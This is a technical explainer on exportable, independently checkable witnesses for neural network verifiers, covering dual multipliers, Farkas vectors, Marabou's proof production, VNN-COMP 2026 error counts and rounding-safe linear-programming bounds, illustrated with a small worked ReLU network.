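# Checkable witnesses for relaxation-based and bound-propagation neural network verifiers

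## What these verifiers compute and why their answers need checking

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove a statement about a network's output for every input in a given region. It covers the whole region, which testing can only sample, by calculating limits that no output can cross. A typical statement is that an image classifier gives the same answer as long as no pixel changes by more than a small amount. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) gives another example from the field's oldest benchmark, an aircraft collision-avoidance network, which must not advise "clear of conflict" if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

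Most verifiers return one of three answers: the property holds, it fails, or the result is unknown. They are large programs written for speed, and most compute in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so the answer "holds" can be wrong. A witness is data a verifier exports along with its answer so a small separate program can check the answer without trusting the verifier. Many authors call this a "certificate" or "proof".

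### A network small enough to check by hand

A ReLU network alternates between linear layers and an activation function. Each linear layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and adds a constant to each sum. The rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), then replaces every negative result with zero. A hidden neuron consists of one weighted sum, with its constant, followed by a ReLU.

The property usually requires an output quantity, called the margin, to stay positive while each input varies between its own lower and upper limits. These limits define the input box. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, express classification this way by appending a linear layer that subtracts each rival class's score from the correct class's score.

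The following network has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons and one output:

- z1 = x1 + 0.5 x2 + 0.5
- z2 = x1 − 0.5 x2 + 0.5
- h1 = ReLU(z1) and h2 = ReLU(z2)
- f = 3.5 − h1 − h2

The property to verify is that the margin f is positive on the whole box, and it holds. The sum h1 + h2 is a convex function of the inputs, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the box. Its values at the four corners are 3, 3, 0 and 0, so the minimum of f is 0.5. Checking only the corners works here because both hidden neurons enter f with a minus sign. Verifiers need other methods because the minimum can lie inside the box when the signs are mixed or there are more layers, and because a box with n inputs has 2ⁿ corners.

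### Bounding the margin

The method that needs the least computation is interval bound propagation, which computes a lower and an upper limit for every quantity, layer by layer. To get the lower limit of a weighted sum, it uses the lower limit of each input with a positive weight and the upper limit of each input with a negative weight. In the example, z1 is at least −1 − 0.5 + 0.5 = −1 and at most 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2, and z2 has the same range, so both neurons have intermediate bounds l = −1 and u = 2. Both h1 and h2 then lie between 0 and 2, and f is at least 3.5 − 2 − 2 = −0.5.

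So the interval method fails to prove a true property, because it bounds the two neurons separately. It allows z1 and z2 to both equal 2, even though z1 reaches 2 only when x2 = 1 and z2 reaches 2 only when x2 = −1.

A linear relaxation keeps it. The idea is to replace each ReLU by linear inequalities that every true computation satisfies, although other points may satisfy them too. If l is at least 0, the neuron is always active and h = z. If u is at most 0, then h = 0. Only a neuron whose bounds have opposite signs, an unstable neuron, needs an approximation, and the usual one consists of three inequalities:

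- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The third inequality keeps h on or below the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). ReLU is convex, so its graph never rises above that line between those points. Together the inequalities enclose a triangle in the (z, h) plane, which is why this is called the triangle relaxation. With l = −1 and u = 2, the third inequality is h ≤ (2/3)(z + 1). It is loosest at z = 0, where it allows h to be as high as 2/3 although the real neuron outputs 0.

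Both neurons in the example are unstable. Adding their upper lines gives h1 + h2 ≤ (2/3)(z1 + z2 + 2). Since z1 + z2 = 2 x1 + 1, the right-hand side equals (2/3)(2 x1 + 3), which is at most 10/3. So f is at least 3.5 − 10/3 = 1/6, and the property holds. This relaxation cannot give a better bound, because the point x1 = 1, x2 = 0, h1 = h2 = 5/3 satisfies all the inequalities and has f = 1/6. The real network computes h1 = h2 = 3/2 at that input.

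A linear program (LP) minimises or maximises a linear function subject to linear inequalities. Standard solvers can handle very large LPs, and weak duality makes their answers checkable. We can write the relaxation's inequalities as Av ≤ b, where v lists the variables, and the quantity we want to bound from above as gᵀv, where g holds its coefficients. If a vector λ satisfies λ ≥ 0, λᵀA = gᵀ and λᵀb ≤ β, then gᵀv ≤ β at every point of the relaxation. This holds because multiplying true inequalities by nonnegative numbers and adding them gives another true inequality, so gᵀv = λᵀAv ≤ λᵀb ≤ β.

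In the example, gᵀv is h1 + h2 and β is 10/3. The entries of λ are the dual multipliers. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) lists the same three conditions for a checker to verify in a dual certificate. The multipliers can serve as a witness because none of these conditions depends on how a solver found λ or on whether λ gives the best possible bound.

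Verifiers in the CROWN family pass linear bounds backwards through the layers instead of using a general LP solver. For each unstable neuron, they use the same upper line and a single lower line h ≥ αz, where the slope α can be any value from 0 to 1. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known member, α,β-CROWN, and compares the running time of one such backward pass to that of an ordinary gradient calculation.

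Sometimes the relaxation is too loose to prove a true property. With 3.2 in place of 3.5, the example's true minimum would be 0.2, so the property would still hold, but the relaxed bound would be about −0.13. Branch and bound then splits the problem into cases, by dividing an input range or fixing the sign of an unstable neuron, and computes a new bound for each case. The property is proved once every undivided case, or leaf, has a positive bound.

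### Rounding

The reasoning so far assumes real numbers. Li and colleagues state a theorem that backward propagation yields a true lower bound, but it also assumes exact arithmetic. A running verifier uses floating-point numbers, which have 24 significant bits in single precision and 53 in double, so the processor rounds every result to fit.

Szász and colleagues illustrate the effect with 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which comes to 0 in single precision and 1 in double. The order of the terms can also change the result. In double precision with downward rounding, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1.

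In the example network, rounding error appears at the first division. The slope 2/3 has no finite binary expansion, and the nearest double-precision number is slightly smaller. A line from (−1, 0) with that rounded slope has height 2 − 2⁻⁵³ at z = 2, where the neuron's true value is 2, so the upper bound is false by about 10⁻¹⁶. This error is harmless when the margin is 1/6. But a verifier for a large network performs many millions of roundings, and its computed margin may be close to zero. A verdict alone includes neither the number of roundings nor the margin.

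Numerical error has made verifiers accept false properties, as Cordeiro and colleagues recount. Some developers take precautions against this. The makers of PyRAT, a verifier from the French research agency CEA, claim that it is floating-point sound when it runs on a CPU. A separate question is whether the deployed network, itself a floating-point program, matches the real-valued function. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) points out that the answer depends on number types and numerical optimisations that idealised models hide.

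### Unequal evidence for the two verdicts

Verifiers commonly treat their task as a search for a counterexample, an input in the box where the property fails. The verdict "sat" (satisfiable) means that a counterexample exists, and "unsat" means that none exists, so the property is proved.

A sat verdict is easy to check. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) calls the counterexample itself an efficient proof, because one can run it through the network and check the output. If the constant in the example were 2.9, the input (1, 0) would refute the property, since z1 = z2 = 1.5 and so f = 2.9 − 3 = −0.1.

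The field's annual competition, VNN-COMP, checks sat verdicts this way. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) explains that the organisers discard the output a tool reports and run the network on the submitted input themselves, using a fixed version of ONNX Runtime. The input must satisfy the specification exactly. If the output meets the conditions for a counterexample only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool keeps its points, but the organisers do not use the result to penalise tools that answered unsat. The reference run also uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding still leaves some cases uncertain.

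An unsat verdict normally comes with nothing the reader can run to check it. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) attributes the difficulty of producing a checkable proof to the NP-hardness of verification, and warns that recording the whole proof may take a lot of memory even for small networks. With branch and bound, the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Short, quickly checkable witnesses probably don't exist for every unsat verdict. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, so such witnesses would imply NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false. This limit applies only to the worst case, and many individual properties have short proofs, such as the three-line proof of the 1/6 bound above.

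### Errors at VNN-COMP 2026

The competition gives 10 points for a correct verdict of either kind and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. Thirteen tools competed in 2026, and the regular track had 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. Ladner and colleagues list eight tools with at least one incorrect result in that track.

| Tool | Incorrect results | Unsat verdicts credited | Where the penalties fell |
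|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 254 | 17 benchmarks, with 661 on safeNLP |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 1,639 | safeNLP 86, SoundnessBench 8 |
| nnenum | 58 | 683 | safeNLP 54, three other benchmarks 4 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 544 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 799 | Distribution shifts 7, ACAS Xu 3 |
| SobolBox | 2 | 204 | cGAN |
| CORA | 1 | 878 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1,982 | SoundnessBench |

Some of these results are bad counterexamples rather than false proofs. The organisers include missing counterexamples in the count and publish no breakdown. The clearest case is Agate, whose developer reports that a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples made them invalid. The 94 results for NeuralSAT and the 58 for nnenum may also mix bad counterexamples with wrong claims of safety.

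Most of the penalties came from safeNLP, whose text classifiers have a single hidden layer of 128 neurons, so network size does not explain the errors. α,β-CROWN's only penalty and eight of NeuralSAT's came from SoundnessBench. Its designers built it around counterexamples that ordinary search rarely finds, to catch verifiers that report false properties as verified.

The count can also be too low. When tools disagree, the organisers put the burden of proof on the one that claims a violation, so an unsat verdict stands unless somebody produces a valid counterexample. On a benchmark of 200 vision-transformer instances, ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, answered unsat on all 200, compared with 123 for the next best tool, α,β-CROWN. Nobody found a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. ACT may have a stronger method for these networks, or it may have a bug, and the scores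 don't show which. The benchmark's creators caution that it may not expose unsound verifiers, because they filtered out most instances with known counterexamples.

SobolBox samples and optimises inputs, and answers unsat when the range of outputs it has found contains no violation. Its author calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound". The competition's scoring rules don't distinguish a correct guess from a proof, so 204 of these verdicts were credited as correct. On the cGAN image-generation benchmark, SobolBox received credit for nine unsat verdicts, one more than any other tool.

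Ladner and colleagues name a remedy as a longer-term goal for the competition: to require solvers to produce proofs for their unsat verdicts.

### Producer and checker

Requiring proofs from a verifier makes sense only if somebody can check them more reliably than the verifier found them. The standard arrangement uses two programs, a producer and a checker. The producer searches for a witness. This program can be large, heuristic and fast, and it may run in single precision on a graphics processor. The checker reads the network, the property and the witness, and accepts only if the witness establishes the property. A bug in the producer can waste time or lead to a rejected result, but it cannot make a correct checker accept a false property.

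According to Cordeiro and colleagues, checkable witnesses make it enough to verify the checker instead of the verifier, which is commonly intractable to verify. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) likewise allows an untrusted solver if the certificates are small, explicit and machine-checkable.

How a producer was written also stops mattering. Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, was built over two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code. The organisers credited it with 1,947 unsat verdicts and recorded no incorrect result. That is good evidence about the tool in general, but a user who depends on one verdict would still be better off with a witness for it.

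The division comes from SAT solving, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) presents formally verified checkers for LRAT, a format for proofs that a formula is unsatisfiable. One of them is proved to accept only if the input file parses to a formula and that formula is unsatisfiable. The theorem covers parsing because a checker that misreads its input can accept a valid proof about a different formula.

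The trusted computing base is everything that must be correct for an accepted result to be true. For a neural network checker, it includes the checking code, the code that reads the network and property files, the compiler and the hardware. Even a formal proof about the checker can miss an error in it. The developers in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* deliberately damaged their checker to test their safeguards. A version with two exit calls swapped still passed formal verification, even though it printed "verified" every time it rejected a proof. The developers have since changed the design.

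File formats have been a weak point in neural network verification. The first version of VNN-LIB, the competition's language for stating properties, had no well-defined syntax. Ladner and colleagues report that each tool had its own parser and the parsers differed subtly in what they accepted. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar, strict typing and ready-made parsers in several programming languages.

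## Dual solutions as witnesses

The multipliers that prove f ≥ 1/6 in the example network are about the simplest witness a verifier can export. A checker needs the relaxed network as a linear program to verify them. Substituting the formulas for z1 and z2 into the triangle inequalities leaves four variables (x1, x2, h1 and h2) and ten constraints. Since f = 3.5 − h1 − h2, a lower bound on f requires an upper bound on h1 + h2.

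| Constraint | Where it comes from | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 3 h1 − 2 x1 − x2 ≤ 3 | upper line of neuron 1 | 1/3 |
| 3 h2 − 2 x1 + x2 ≤ 3 | upper line of neuron 2 | 1/3 |
| x1 ≤ 1 | input box | 4/3 |
| −x1 ≤ 1, x2 ≤ 1, −x2 ≤ 1 | input box | 0 |
| −h1 ≤ 0, −h2 ≤ 0 | h ≥ 0 | 0 |
| x1 + 0.5 x2 − h1 ≤ −0.5 | h1 ≥ z1 | 0 |
| x1 − 0.5 x2 − h2 ≤ −0.5 | h2 ≥ z2 | 0 |

The checker should build the constraints itself from the network and the property. If it took them from the producer, a bug there could introduce a false constraint, and the arithmetic would still come out right. The upper lines also depend on the intermediate bounds −1 and 2, which need their own justification. From the producer, the checker takes only the last column, and it works through these steps:

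1. It tests that no multiplier is negative, because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it.
2. It multiplies each constraint by its multiplier and adds the results. The two upper lines give h1 + h2 ≤ 2 + (4/3) x1, and 4/3 times x1 ≤ 1 turns this into h1 + h2 ≤ 10/3.
3. It compares the left side with the target, h1 + h2, and rejects the witness if any coefficient differs.
4. It computes f ≥ 3.5 − 10/3 = 1/6 and accepts, because 1/6 is positive.

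These steps do not test whether 10/3 is the best possible bound, so a bad solver can loosen the bound but cannot make the checker accept a false one. Suppose a solver stops early and returns 0.34 for each upper line, 0.02 for each of the constraints −h1 ≤ 0 and −h2 ≤ 0, and 1.36 for x1 ≤ 1. The sum is then h1 + h2 ≤ 3.4, so f ≥ 0.1. This bound is weaker than 1/6 but still proves the property. With 0.4, 0.2 and 1.6 instead, the sum is h1 + h2 ≤ 4, which gives f ≥ −0.5. This bound is also true, but it does not prove the property, so the checker rejects the witness.

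The witness can also leave out the multipliers for the variables' own limits. After adding the upper lines, the checker has h1 + h2 ≤ 2 + (4/3) x1. The coefficient of x1 is positive, so the checker can tell that the worst case is x1 = 1, and the witness needs only the two numbers 1/3 and 1/3. If every variable has finite limits, the checker can treat any leftover term this way, so any nonnegative multipliers give a true bound. For instance, setting both multipliers to zero leaves h1 and h2 at their upper limits of 2 and gives the interval bound of −0.5. The checker can handle multipliers that a solver has rounded, such as 0.3333 for 1/3, in the same way.

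### Proving that constraints contradict each other

Many verifiers search for a counterexample rather than maximise an objective. They add the negated property to the constraints Ax ≤ b and use an LP solver to check whether any point satisfies them all. If none does, the witness is a Farkas vector, a vector of multipliers λ ≥ 0 with λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0. Any point that satisfied the constraints would also satisfy their weighted sum, 0 ≤ λᵀb, which is false because λᵀb is negative, so no such point exists.

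In the example, the negation of f > 0 is h1 + h2 ≥ 3.5, or −h1 − h2 ≤ −3.5. Adding this inequality with multiplier 1 to the earlier sum gives 0 ≤ 10/3 − 3.5 = −1/6. So a witness for a bound becomes a Farkas vector with one extra entry. Conversely, if the multiplier of the negated property is positive, dividing the whole Farkas vector by that multiplier recovers a bound on the margin.

If that multiplier is 0, the other constraints contradict each other whatever the property is. This happens when a case split produces a case with no inputs. Suppose a verifier has restricted the example's box to x1 ≥ 0.5 and then considers the case where neuron 1 is inactive (z1 ≤ 0). z1 is at least 0.5 there, so the case is empty. The proof adds x1 + 0.5 x2 ≤ −0.5, −x1 ≤ −0.5 and half of −x2 ≤ 1, which gives 0 ≤ −0.5. An LP solver minimising the margin here would report that the problem is infeasible and would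 have no optimal dual solution to export, so the verifier needs the Farkas form.

### Multipliers without an LP solver

Some verifiers find multipliers without solving a linear program. Two 2018 papers established this approach: *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, by Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues, and *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter.

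Dvijotham and colleagues used Lagrangian relaxation, which replaces an equation with a penalty for breaking it. In the example, z1 and z2 become free variables between −1 and 2, and the equations that define them receive multipliers μ1 and μ2. The bound is the minimum of

3.5 − ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2) + μ1(z1 − x1 − 0.5 x2 − 0.5) + μ2(z2 − x1 + 0.5 x2 − 0.5)

over all these variables, chosen independently. For a true network computation both brackets are zero and the expression equals f. The minimum over the larger set of points therefore cannot exceed the true minimum of f. This holds for any μ1 and μ2, including negative ones, because they multiply equations.

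The minimum is easy to compute because it separates into one small problem per neuron and one for the inputs. With μ1 = μ2 = 2/3, each neuron contributes (2/3)z − ReLU(z), which is at least −2/3. The inputs contribute −(4/3) x1 − 2/3, which is at least −2. The total is 3.5 − 4/3 − 2 = 1/6, the same bound as before. Setting both multipliers to 0.6 gives a bound of 0.1, and setting both to 0 gives the interval bound again, −0.5.

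The agreement at 2/3 follows from LP duality. Before the substitution for z1, the upper line of neuron 1 is 3 h1 − 2 z1 ≤ 2. Multiplying this inequality by 1/3 gives a term −(2/3) z1, and canceling that term requires a multiplier of 2/3 on the equation for z1.

Wong and Kolter started from the dual of the triangle relaxation and showed that one backward pass through a "dual network" computes a valid, though not necessarily optimal, set of multipliers. The dual network uses the original weights transposed, and the pass scales values at unstable neurons by factors such as u/(u − l), which is 2/3 in the example. Wong and Kolter used the resulting bounds to train provably robust networks. For checking purposes, both methods produce the same kind of object as an LP solver.

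### Farkas vectors in Marabou

In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added this kind of witness to Marabou, a verifier that combines its own Simplex LP solver with case splits. They knew of no earlier neural network verifier that could produce proofs of unsat verdicts.

Marabou stores the linear part of the network as equations, with a lower and an upper bound on each variable. A witness is a vector w with one entry of either sign per equation. The checker multiplies each equation by its entry in w and adds the results, which gives a weighted sum of variables that must equal 0. It then replaces each variable with its upper bound if its coefficient is positive and its lower bound if its coefficient is negative. If the total is below 0, the equations and bounds contradict each other.

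In the encoding that *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* describes, the linear part includes h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z but not the sloping upper line. Without that line the example needs case splits, because the point x1 = 1, x2 = 0, h1 = h2 = 2 satisfies every remaining constraint and has f = −0.5. Consider the leaf where both neurons are active. Its equations, each written with 0 on the right, are:

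- x1 + 0.5 x2 + 0.5 − z1 = 0
- x1 − 0.5 x2 + 0.5 − z2 = 0
- z1 − h1 = 0
- z2 − h2 = 0
- 3.5 − h1 − h2 − f = 0

The vector w = (1, 1, 1, 1, −1) combines the equations into 2 x1 + f − 2.5 = 0. A counterexample has f ≤ 0 and the box requires x1 ≤ 1, so the left side is at most −0.5 and cannot equal 0, which closes the leaf. A complete proof is a tree of cases in which each leaf holds either such a vector or, if a variable's bounds already conflict, just the name of that variable.

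Marabou can collect these vectors during its normal search. The Simplex method changes its equations only by adding multiples of them together, so every equation it reaches is a weighted sum of the original ones, with the entries of w as weights. Bound tightening is harder to record because a run may tighten bounds many thousands of times, each time using earlier results, and storing a proof for every step would take too much memory. Isac and colleagues keep two vectors per variable, one for deriving its current lower bound from the original bounds and one for its upper bound. When a bound improves, Marabou computes the new vector from those of the bounds it used. With n variables and m equations, this takes space proportional to n × m, however many steps the run contains. If a variable's lower bound ever exceeds its upper bound, subtracting the lower bound's vector from the upper bound's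 gives the Farkas vector.

Some bounds have no such vector because they follow from the ReLU function itself. In the example, z1 ≤ 2 implies h1 ≤ 2, but the linear facts h1 ≥ 0 and h1 ≥ z1 put no upper limit on h1. Marabou records such a bound as a lemma, which contains a vector that proves the original bound and the name of the ReLU rule that derives the new bound from it. The checker accepts only rules on a fixed list, and later vectors can use the new bound as if it had been given.

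### Failed leaves, overhead and proof size

Isac and colleagues tested the system on ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, using four properties for each of 45 networks. Marabou answered unsat on 113 of the 180 queries, and the proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves in total. The check failed on 77 leaves, and 97 of the 113 proofs passed in full. The developers gave the 77 failed leaves to cvc5, a general-purpose solver that uses sound arithmetic, which took under 20 seconds per leaf to confirm that all were unsatisfiable. In their conference slides, Isac and colleagues concluded that all of Marabou's answers on the benchmark were correct, including those with incorrect proofs.

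Producing the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average. The overhead would probably be larger relative to Marabou with all its components enabled, because the developers had switched off the bound-tightening components that could not yet produce proofs. Marabou's preprocessing ran before proof production started, so the proofs don't cover it, and a preprocessing error could lead to a valid proof about the wrong constraints.

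Proof size was a bigger problem than running time. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* counts the vectors in Marabou's proofs on six benchmarks, where the average per query ranges from about 25,550 for a small robot-navigation network to 302,021 for ACAS Xu. An ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden neurons and roughly 600 equations in this encoding, so storing 302,021 vectors in full would take about 1.5 gigabytes in double precision, though storing only the nonzero entries would take less. With a 16-gigabyte limit, the original system ran out of memory on 57 of the 180 queries.

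Most of the stored vectors belonged to lemmas that the final proof did not need. A Farkas vector needs only one limit, upper or lower, for each variable in its sum, so a program can trace which lemmas a leaf depends on and delete the rest. It can also delete a lemma if the contradiction holds without it, as when replacing the learned limit with the original one raises the total from −2 to only −1. Together, these steps cut the average ACAS Xu proof to 52,890 vectors. Every leaf has to keep its vector, so at least 82% of the original vectors belonged to unnecessary lemmas. Tracing dependencies alone eliminated the memory failures and raised the number of unsat results from 82 to 107, although 29 queries now ran out of time.

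Cordeiro and colleagues note that the original checker is part of Marabou itself, which makes it less independent than a separate program. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) points out that it was also written in C++ with floating-point arithmetic, and replaces it with a checker that uses exact arithmetic. Isac and colleagues had argued that checking is numerically more stable than solving because it involves no division. That is a fair point, but the additions and multiplications still round, and a total that should be zero can come out slightly negative. An accepted proof from the original checker is therefore good evidence against errors in Marabou's search, but it doesn't establish a contradiction in exact arithmetic.

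### Gokavarapu's rational certificates

Chandrasekhar Gokavarapu's *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification*, from December 2025, requires every number in a witness to be a fraction and every check to be exact. Its two basic kinds of witness are dual multipliers, which prove a bound, and Farkas vectors, which prove a contradiction. A set of rules, which Gokavarapu calls a proof calculus, determines what a verifier may conclude from them. A case is closed once a bound proves the property for that case or a Farkas vector proves that the case contains no counterexample. A bound with a valid witness can also join the constraints and support later steps.

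The companion paper, *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025), shows how such a bound can prove the sign of a neuron's pre-activation. Let s = −2x − 1/5 be the pre-activation, with x between 0 and 1. Adding twice −x ≤ 0 to s + 2x ≤ −1/5 gives s ≤ −1/5. The neuron is therefore always inactive, so the verifier can replace its output with 0 and drop the relaxation.

Requiring fractions does not rule out any proofs in principle. Gokavarapu shows by LP duality that if the constraints have rational coefficients and at least one solution, every true linear bound has a rational witness. A second theorem shows that any contradictory set of constraints in d variables has a Farkas vector with at most d + 1 nonzero entries, however many constraints there are. The Farkas vector for the example network has four nonzero entries, within the theorem's limit of five. The producer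 may need to solve another linear program to find such a short vector.

Gokavarapu also claims that checking takes time linear in the number of nonzero entries in the constraint matrix and in the length of the fractions, because the checker only multiplies a vector by a sparse matrix and compares the results. For a fully connected network, the nonzero entries are mostly the weights, so one check needs about as many multiplications as running the network once. The claim is more convincing for the number of operations than for running time, because adding many fractions with unrelated denominators can produce very long numbers, which take longer to process. Denominators that are all powers of two largely avoid this growth.

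The evidence for the calculus is a worked example with one input x between 0 and 1 and two neurons, z1 = ReLU(2x − 1) and z2 = ReLU(1/2 − x). The property to prove is that y = z1 − z2 is at most 1. Its negation, y > 1, is a strict inequality, which the basic Farkas form does not handle, so Gokavarapu refutes y ≥ 11/10 instead. Adding z1 ≤ 1, −z2 ≤ 0, y − z1 + z2 ≤ 0 and −y ≤ −11/10 gives the contradiction 0 ≤ −1/10. This proves only that y is below 1.1. A dual bound would prove y ≤ 1 directly, and Desmartin and colleagues prove a version of the Farkas lemma that allows strict inequalities. Gokavarapu released no software and reported no performance measurements, but did give a plan for testing the method on competition benchmarks.

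One example in the companion paper contains an error that the paper's own checking procedure would catch. The constraints are x1 ≤ 1, x2 ≤ 1, z1 ≤ x1/4, z2 ≤ x2/4 and z1 + z2 ≥ 7/12, and the printed Farkas vector is (0, 0, 1, 1, 1). The terms −x1/4 − x2/4 do not cancel in the weighted sum, so an exact checker would reject the vector. The constraints are still contradictory, and the vector (1/4, 1/4, 1, 1, 1) proves it by giving 0 ≤ −1/12.

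## Safe bounds from approximate dual solutions

A floating-point solver returns multipliers that satisfy the dual equations only approximately, because it stops once the error falls below a tolerance and has to round even an exact answer such as 1/3. A checker that required λᵀA = gᵀ to hold exactly would reject almost every witness from such a solver. It instead needs a safe bound, which is computed from the approximate multipliers but holds in exact arithmetic. Arnold Neumaier and Oleg Shcherbina published the standard method in 2004. *A Review of Computation of Mathematically Rigorous Bounds on Optima of Linear Programs*, by Guilbeau, Hossain and colleagues, restates it and corrects two errors.

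### The residual correction

Suppose every point v of the relaxation satisfies Av ≤ b, each variable vⱼ has a known lower and upper limit, and the checker needs an upper bound on gᵀv. Given any vector λ from the producer, the checker takes four steps:

1. It replaces every negative multiplier with 0. Solvers often return a value such as −10⁻¹² where the true multiplier is 0.
2. It computes the residual r = g − Aᵀλ, the part of the target's coefficients that the weighted constraints fail to reproduce. If its arithmetic rounds, it computes an interval that contains each entry.
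3. For each variable, it finds the greatest value of rⱼvⱼ within the variable's limits. A positive rⱼ calls for the upper limit and a negative one for the lower limit.
4. It adds these values to λᵀb, rounding upward.

The proof takes one line. For every point v of the relaxation,

gᵀv = λᵀAv + rᵀv ≤ λᵀb + (greatest value of rᵀv within the limits).

The equality restates the definition of r, so it holds however far λ is from optimal. The inequality uses only Av ≤ b, λ ≥ 0 and the limits. Clipping has to come before computing r because it changes λ and therefore r.

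In papers on linear programming, the problem is usually to minimise cᵀx subject to Ax ≥ b, with multipliers y. The residual is then r = c − Aᵀy, and the safe lower bound is yᵀb plus the minimum of rᵀx within the limits on x. The proof is the same with the inequality reversed.

In the example network, suppose the producer rounds the multiplier of each upper line from 1/3 to 0.3333. Adding the two lines gives 0.9999 (h1 + h2) − 1.3332 x1 ≤ 1.9998. The residual is 0.0001 for each hidden neuron and 1.3332 for x1. Since x1 is at most 1 and h1 and h2 are at most 2, the residual terms add at most 1.3332 + 0.0004. So h1 + h2 is at most 3.3334 and f is at least 0.1666. Exact multipliers give 0.16667, so rounding to four digits lowers the bound by less than 0.0001.

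Without the 0.0004, the bound would be h1 + h2 ≤ 3.3330. The constraints do not imply this bound, because the relaxation contains a point where h1 + h2 = 10/3.

If both upper lines have the same multiplier λ, the corrected bound on h1 + h2 is 4 − 2λ for λ up to 1/3 and 10λ for larger λ. The bound loosens in proportion to the error in λ but always remains valid.

Only the checker's own additions and multiplications can introduce a dangerous error, and the checker can control this error by rounding each operation in the safe direction. Guilbeau and colleagues recommend using an interval arithmetic library for this instead of hand-written rounding instructions, because the library is less error-prone and gives tighter bounds.

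### Wrong signs and wrong limits

Guilbeau and colleagues found two sign errors in the 2004 paper. Its second formulation has constraints with a lower and an upper bound, each with its own multiplier, and the paper subtracts the two multipliers in the wrong order. Its pseudo-code also adds c to Aᵀλ in two lines where it should subtract c. Many later papers cited the method without reporting either mistake. Guilbeau and colleagues noticed them only after their branch-and-bound program, GlobSol, produced contradictory results.

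They measured the effect on a portfolio problem with four variables, whose minimum is about 14,666.67. The printed scheme gave a lower bound of −30,333.34, which is valid but too loose to be useful. When they negated the objective, the minimum became −18,000, and the printed scheme gave an invalid lower bound of −3,022.57. The corrected scheme gave valid bounds of 14,526.39 for the original problem and −18,962.81 for the negated one, about 1% and 5% below the minimum.

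The preprint of *Valid Linear Programming Bounds for Exact Mixed-Integer Programming*, by Steffy and Wolter, contains a similar error. Its formula pairs positive residuals with lower limits and negative residuals with upper limits, which is backwards. In the example, it would add nothing for the hidden neurons, whose lower limit is 0, so it would return the invalid bound 3.3330. Hoen and Gleixner (2024) give the correct pairing in *Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming*.

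Solvers also use different sign conventions for the multipliers they report. If a producer uses the wrong sign, the proof is lost because the checker clips the multipliers to 0 and falls back on the interval bound, which is −0.5 in the example. The same mistake in the checker could make it accept a false property, so the few lines that implement the correction should be tested on problems with known answers, with both signs of the objective.

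Guilbeau and colleagues also warn about limits that a user puts into the formula but not into the linear program. The formula is valid only if every point that matters obeys those limits. Suppose the checker used h1 ≤ 1 and h2 ≤ 1 in the example, where the true limit is 2. With multipliers of 0.3333, it would conclude f ≥ 0.1668, which is above the relaxation's actual minimum. With multipliers of 0, it would conclude f ≥ 1.5, although the network reaches 0.5. Rewriting a linear program in an equivalent form carries a similar risk, because the safe formula has to change with it.

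### Missing limits

If a variable has no upper limit and its residual is positive, the third step gives infinity instead of a finite bound. This happens however small the residual is, since even 10⁻¹⁵ times an unbounded variable is unbounded.

When a neural network's inputs lie in a bounded box, interval bound propagation always gives every variable a finite range. These ranges become part of the proof, and the checker must derive them itself or check a witness for them.

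These bounds should also be reasonably tight. If the upper bounds on h1 and h2 were 2,000, the residual terms 0.0001 (h1 + h2) could reach 0.4, and the bound on f would fall to −0.233. Real solvers usually leave residuals much smaller than 0.0001. With a residual of 10⁻⁹ at each of 10,000 hidden neurons and outputs of at most 100, the correction is at most 0.001.

Christian Jansson published a version in 2004 that works even when some variables lack limits. The sign of each residual determines whether the correction uses the variable's upper or lower limit, so the method looks for multipliers for which the limits it needs exist. If the solver's first multipliers fail this check, the method perturbs the linear program slightly, solves it again and repeats the check. In the example, raising the multipliers from 0.3333 to 0.3334 changes the residual of each hidden neuron from 0.0001 to −0.0002.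 The correction then uses only the lower limit h ≥ 0 and gives h1 + h2 ≤ 3.3340 and f ≥ 0.1660. If a variable has no limit on either side, its residual must be exactly zero, so Jansson computes intervals that provably contain multipliers that make it zero.

The proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no packing of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid stacking, was an early use of recomputed LP bounds. In *Some algorithms arising in the proof of the Kepler conjecture*, Thomas Hales describes solving the linear programs with the commercial solver CPLEX and then recomputing each bound in interval arithmetic. For one group of problems, Hales chose the dual solution that maximized the smallest slack in its inequalities, which left room for rounding in the interval check. A producer of neural network witnesses could do the same, accepting a slightly weaker bound to get a witness that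 is easier to check.

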